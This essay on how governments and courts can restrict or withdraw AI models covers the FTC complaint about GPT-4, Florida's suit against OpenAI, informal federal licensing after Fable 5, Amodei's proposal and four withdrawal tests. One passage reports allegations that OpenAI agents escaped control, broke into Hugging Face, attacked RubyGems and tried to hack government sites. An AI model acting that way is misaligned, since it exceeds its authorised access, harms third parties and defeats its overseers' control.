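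American consumer law has a more precise test. Under Section 5 of the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters. State consumer laws are often similar, but a state attorney general has to persuade a judge to order a withdrawal or restriction.

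President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gave the federal government no new power to remove a model. According to Just Security, the order's main provisions use the word "voluntary" twice, and the president could not lawfully have required approval without some basis in statute. When officials wanted Fable 5 offline ten days later, they used export controls.

### The 2023 complaint about GPT-4

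The Center for AI and Digital Policy complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The complaint, *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023), opens by asking the FTC to "enjoin further commercial releases of GPT-4", and its closing list of requests includes a halt to "further commercial deployment of GPT". Neither phrase clearly covers a service that people were already using, so people later disagreed about whether the group wanted to stop new releases or suspend existing ones. But the group also wanted the FTC to find that the release of GPT-4 had broken the law, and such a finding would have made it hard to leave the existing service alone.

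The group's remaining requests were milder. It asked for independent assessment of GPT products before any future deployment and throughout their life cycle, compliance with the FTC's guidance on AI, a public system for reporting incidents, and basic standards for the whole market.

Much of the complaint's evidence came from OpenAI's own technical report and "system card" describing GPT-4's risks. In them, the company acknowledged that the model could reproduce "harmful stereotypical and demeaning associations" and that its safety measures were limited and "remain brittle". The complaint also quoted a senator's letter about My AI, a Snapchat chatbot that used OpenAI's technology. Researchers had got it to tell a child how to cover up a bruise before a visit from child-protection officers.

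This evidence fits the legal tests badly. OpenAI's admissions showed that GPT-4 had faults, but the FTC would also have needed evidence of how much injury those faults caused or were likely to cause, and whether the benefits outweighed it. It is also hard to accuse a company of hiding faults it has published, although few chatbot users read system cards. The group relied partly on international AI principles as "established public policies", which the FTC Act allows as supporting evidence but not as the primary basis for a finding.

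Anyone can send the FTC a complaint, and the agency decides whether to pursue it, so OpenAI did not have to file a defence. In a statement on safety a week later, the company said it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it. That work doesn't resolve the complaint about independence. Outside experts such as Aviv Ovadya had tested the model, but OpenAI had chosen them and decided what to do about their findings.

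Newspapers reported in July 2023 that the FTC had opened an investigation into OpenAI. The agency did not stop the later releases of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-6.

### Florida's request for an injunction

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, went further and sued OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in Highlands County on 1 June, names five OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman. It has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, and seeks damages and civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The case was in federal court for part of the summer, until a judge ruled in September that it belonged in state court (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026).

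On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continues. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, lists what he wants the court to do:

- stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails
- bar minors in Florida from ChatGPT
- stop OpenAI from collecting data from children under 13 without a parent's consent and other safeguards
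- stop it from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy
- limit ChatGPT's human-like manner, including its use of the first person
- stop ChatGPT from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

All of these requests would leave ChatGPT available to adults. Most would restrict the existing service, while the one about new models is closer to the pause on training that the 2023 open letter called for.

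Uthmeier's evidence divides in the same way. For the halt in development, he cites cases in which OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, got out of control. They broke into Hugging Face, attacked the coding service RubyGems, tried to hack US government websites and gained access to an Australian health department site. He also cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. For the restrictions on minors, he relies on researchers who tested how ChatGPT treats young users and concluded that "there are no guardrails", and he alleges that OpenAI breaks federal children's privacy law.

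The incidents with agents are good evidence that OpenAI had trouble containing its models, but they have little bearing on whether a 15-year-old should be able to ask ChatGPT about homework. Walker and Lotz (2026) also note in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* that the incidents vary in severity, and that most of those investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm.

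Uthmeier uses the industry's own statements to argue for an injunction. According to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026), he cites Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board and sees "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control in the very near term. He also cites an essay in which OpenAI supports enforced slowdowns if they become necessary, and a letter signed by 1,300 industry workers that makes the same appeal. He concludes that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast" and have publicly endorsed the injunction.

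OpenAI says it wants policies "that apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". This is a fair reply to the argument about the mast, because a company can consistently want a slowdown that binds everyone and resist one that lets its rivals carry on. But the reply doesn't address the evidence about the agents, which would matter even if OpenAI's rivals were just as careless. In June, OpenAI had denied enabling violence and pointed to its safety measures, according to The Daily Record's *Florida becomes first state to sue OpenAI over child safety risks* (2026).

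A Florida judge normally grants a temporary injunction only if the state is likely to win, irreparable harm is likely without the order, no other legal remedy would be adequate, and the order serves the public interest. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company paused training of its most capable models on 20 September and resumed on 1 October with new containment measures. The pause supports the state's case because it suggests that the danger was serious, but resuming with new measures makes an order less urgent. The judge will probably ask why ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched six weeks before the motion, isn't enough to protect minors. OpenAI could also object that one state's court shouldn't decide what a company develops elsewhere for the whole world.

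The press had reported no ruling on the injunction by early December 2026.

### Licensing in practice

Under a licensing system, a company needs an authority's approval before it releases a product. The June executive order expressly did not create such a system for AI, but in October 2026, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* argued that one exists in practice.

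The argument rests on what happened after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 on 12 June. Anthropic had launched the model without any identifiable formal approval. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that its new GPT-5.6 models would at first go only to a limited number of trusted organisations that the federal government had vetted (RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026)). OpenAI said it didn't believe such a process "should become the long-term default", but called it the best way to work with the administration towards wider access.

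After the Fable order, Lee (2026) wondered whether officials were singling out Anthropic or adopting a policy for the whole industry. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, he concludes from the news about GPT-5.6 that the policy is industry-wide. Two cases are limited evidence, and in the second the government made a request that OpenAI could have refused. But OpenAI had just watched a competitor lose its best model overnight, so the request carried an obvious threat.

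Think tanks on the right and left describe the arrangement similarly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right, calls it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left, calls the administration's framework "voluntary" in name only.

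The administration reportedly finished that framework in early August but did not publish it. In November it was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Officials may have good reason to keep particular test questions secret, because a company could train its model to pass them. That doesn't explain why they can't say which models the framework covers, how long a review may take or what result counts as a failure.

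Under an ordinary licensing system, a company at least knows what it must prove and can appeal against a refusal. Under an informal system, companies have no set standard to meet, outsiders can't check whether two companies with similar models get the same treatment, and a company that gives in to a request usually has no decision to challenge in court. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes the result as a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

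The limited release of GPT-5.6 had one clear advantage over the removal of Fable 5. The restriction came before the public had the model, so no developer had an automated task stop halfway through. If a government is going to intervene anyway, it does less damage by delaying a model than by withdrawing it.

### Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his own plan, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, on 10 June 2026, two days before the government took his company's models offline. Until then, Anthropic had mostly supported laws that make companies disclose their tests and incidents. Amodei now argued that the evidence of danger had become clear enough for binding rules, and he proposed a system based on the one used in aviation. A qualified third party would test every AI model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and the government could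 block or reverse the release of any model that didn't meet high safety standards.

The tests would cover four dangers:

- attacks on computer systems
- biological weapons
- loss of human control over AI
- automated research that could speed up the other three.

The government could act only on these, and Amodei wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

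The *Advanced AI Framework* that Anthropic (2026) released with the essay applies to a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency could act against such a developer on four grounds: the developer hasn't published the required reports or evaluations, its evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, the evaluator had too little time or access, or an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards in place. The agency could then seek fines or a ban on releasing further models. It could also have a model already in use restricted, but only "in extreme cases".

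The plan includes several possible checks on the agency. The strictest would bar the agency from acting on its own opinion of a model's danger. It would need one of the four grounds, and it would have to sue instead of issuing an order itself. In an emergency it might impose a temporary measure, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

These checks would have prevented an order like the one against Fable 5, but if the agency can't use its own judgment, its decision depends on the evaluators, and a company would prefer a lenient one. Anthropic recognises this danger of "evaluator shopping" and suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. A finding in the developer's own risk assessment can also count against it, so a candid company may face penalties that a less candid one avoids. Requiring an outside evaluator reduces this problem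 only if the evaluator can find what the company left out.

Evaluation also takes staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a rival plan that would require the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test each model but give it no power to block one. The developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline, so the rule's strength would depend on the centre's capacity to test models on time. The institute adds that because there are roughly five leading laboratories, government assessors could be faster than a private assessment industry, which doesn't yet exist.

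Anthropic has an interest in these rules. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its own dominance. The thresholds partly answer this charge, because they exempt small companies and clearly include Anthropic. But they would also exempt a small laboratory that trains a dangerous model cheaply and publishes its weights, even though nobody could recall that model. Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on a model's abilities may eventually make more sense than one based on training costs.

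### Four tests and one faulty chatbot

Most proposals for ordering a withdrawal rely on one of four tests. Depending on the proposal, the authority must prove serious harm, show that the model is capable enough to be dangerous, show that the company's promised safeguards have failed, or obtain a bad result from an independent assessor.

Suppose a chatbot has 50 million conversations a day, and in 10,000 of them the user asks what dose of a medicine to take. One in 10,000 of those answers recommends a dangerous dose, or one a day. A tenth of the people who receive these answers are seriously injured, about 36 a year. At launch, the company promised that the chatbot would never recommend more than the limit on the label. 200,000 blind people depend on the chatbot to read their post and medicine packets, and no other tool works as well for them.

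| Test | Does the chatbot fail it? | When the authority could act |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of serious harm | Yes | After somebody has traced injuries to the chatbot |
| Capability threshold | No | Never |
| Failure of promised safeguards | Yes | After the first confirmed dangerous answer |
| Third-party assessment of Amodei's four dangers | No | Never |
| Third-party assessment that includes medical advice | Yes | After a well-aimed test |

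Requiring proof of harm before a withdrawal gives the company the most protection, but it is also the slowest test to act on a real danger. If a chatbot were contributing to overdoses, for example, dozens of people might be hurt before anyone made the connection. The advantage is that nobody loses the service over a danger that turns out to be imaginary.

The capability threshold works for dangers that grow with ability, such as hacking, and officials had something like it in mind for models at the level of Mythos. It misses faults such as giving a wrong dose, which an ordinary model can do and a more capable one might do less often.

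The test of promised safeguards is quick to apply and doesn't require anyone to have been harmed. It is also close to existing law on deception, which lets an authority act against claims that lack a reasonable basis. But it gives companies a reason to promise little. If this company had said only that it "takes medical safety seriously", it would have broken no clear promise. It could also comply by deleting the promise and leaving the fault in place. Uthmeier's request that OpenAI stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety has the same limitation, which is presumably one reason he also asks for much more.

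The result of a third-party assessment depends on what the assessor looks for. Amodei's assessors would ask about weapons and loss of control, so they would pass this chatbot even if they did their work perfectly. He designed the plan for catastrophes, and most of the harms that families have taken to court fall outside it. An assessor who did cover medical advice would need to sample about 150 million ordinary conversations at random to have a 95% chance of seeing one dangerous answer, but only 30,000 if they sampled just questions about doses.

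A different fault would reverse several of these results. If the chatbot gave accurate doses but could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, it would fail the capability threshold and Amodei's assessment, while an authority that needed proof of harm would have to wait for an outbreak. That wait makes the proof-of-harm test nearly useless for fast and irreversible harms, though it is much more tolerable for harms that come one at a time.

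None of the four tests takes account of the blind users. Suppose that without the chatbot, one in 5,000 of them would be seriously injured in a year by misreading a packet. That is 40 people, so withdrawing the chatbot would cause more injuries than the 36 it prevented, even though the chatbot failed three of the five versions in the table. Blocking recommendations about doses, while letting the chatbot read labels aloud, would prevent nearly all of those 36 injuries and take very little away from the blind users. The authority must therefore decide both whether it may intervene and which measure to choose. The unfairness test in American consumer law does include benefits, and an authority that used any of the four tests would need a similar step before it ordered a withdrawal.

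### Free speech and favouritism

The power to remove chatbots also gives officials power over what people can read. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that if the White House vets models before release, it can block a company's revenue and use that to extract concessions. An administration might first ask for evidence about hacking and later demand changes to how a model discusses politics. The company would have strong reasons to agree quietly, and users would never know which answers had changed.

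Courts haven't settled how far the US Constitution prevents this, partly because they haven't decided whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. OpenAI has invoked the First Amendment in a suit over the Florida State University shooting. One victim's widow replied that the company can't use it to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The First Amendment objection is weaker against an order that stops a chatbot from writing working attack code than against one that controls its opinions. In Florida, it is probably strongest against the request to limit ChatGPT's use of the first person, since that concerns how the chatbot expresses itself.

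Favouritism is a more immediate worry, because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon when the government removed its models. Officials may have acted in good faith, but they published no reasons that could have shown it. State attorneys general may be tempted to sue a famous company for the attention, since most of them have to win elections, but they do have to convince a judge.

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court considered a state law that required a board of censors to approve films before they could be shown. It held that a censor must go to court to stop a film, that any ban before the court's ruling must be brief, and that the ruling must come promptly. Anthropic's suggestions of lawsuits, lapsing orders and expedited review are much the same, so a law built on them would have a better chance of surviving a free-speech challenge.

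### Reasons, deadlines and appeals

If an authority published its reasons for an order, outside researchers could check them. In the case of Fable 5, they could have done so within days. The usual objection is that describing a flaw helps attackers use it, but the authority could publish the type of harm, the test it applied and how other models performed, and give the full details only to the company and the court. Publishing the results for competing models would also discourage favouritism, because an official would find it harder to act against only one of them.

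Under an open-ended order, the company and its users suffer when officials delay. If the order lapses after, say, 14 days unless a judge extends it, officials have to gather their evidence quickly or lose the measure. American federal courts already have such a limit for emergency orders made without hearing the other side, which normally expire after 14 days. The Italian authority's conditions for ChatGPT had a similar effect on the company, because OpenAI knew what it had to do and by when. A fixed period can be too short to repair some faults, so a judge must be able to extend it when the danger is still there.

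An appeal does little good if the ruling comes too late. The court in Rome annulled OpenAI's fine 16 months after the authority imposed it. That was soon enough for a fine, which can be refunded, but a suspended company and its users can't get back the weeks they lose. The Fable 5 order ended before any judge had ruled on it. A court reviewing a suspension would have to hold a hearing within days, with technical advisers ready to test the model. It would also need to hear from people who depend on the chatbot, because the company may settle with the government on terms that suit the company but leave some users without access.
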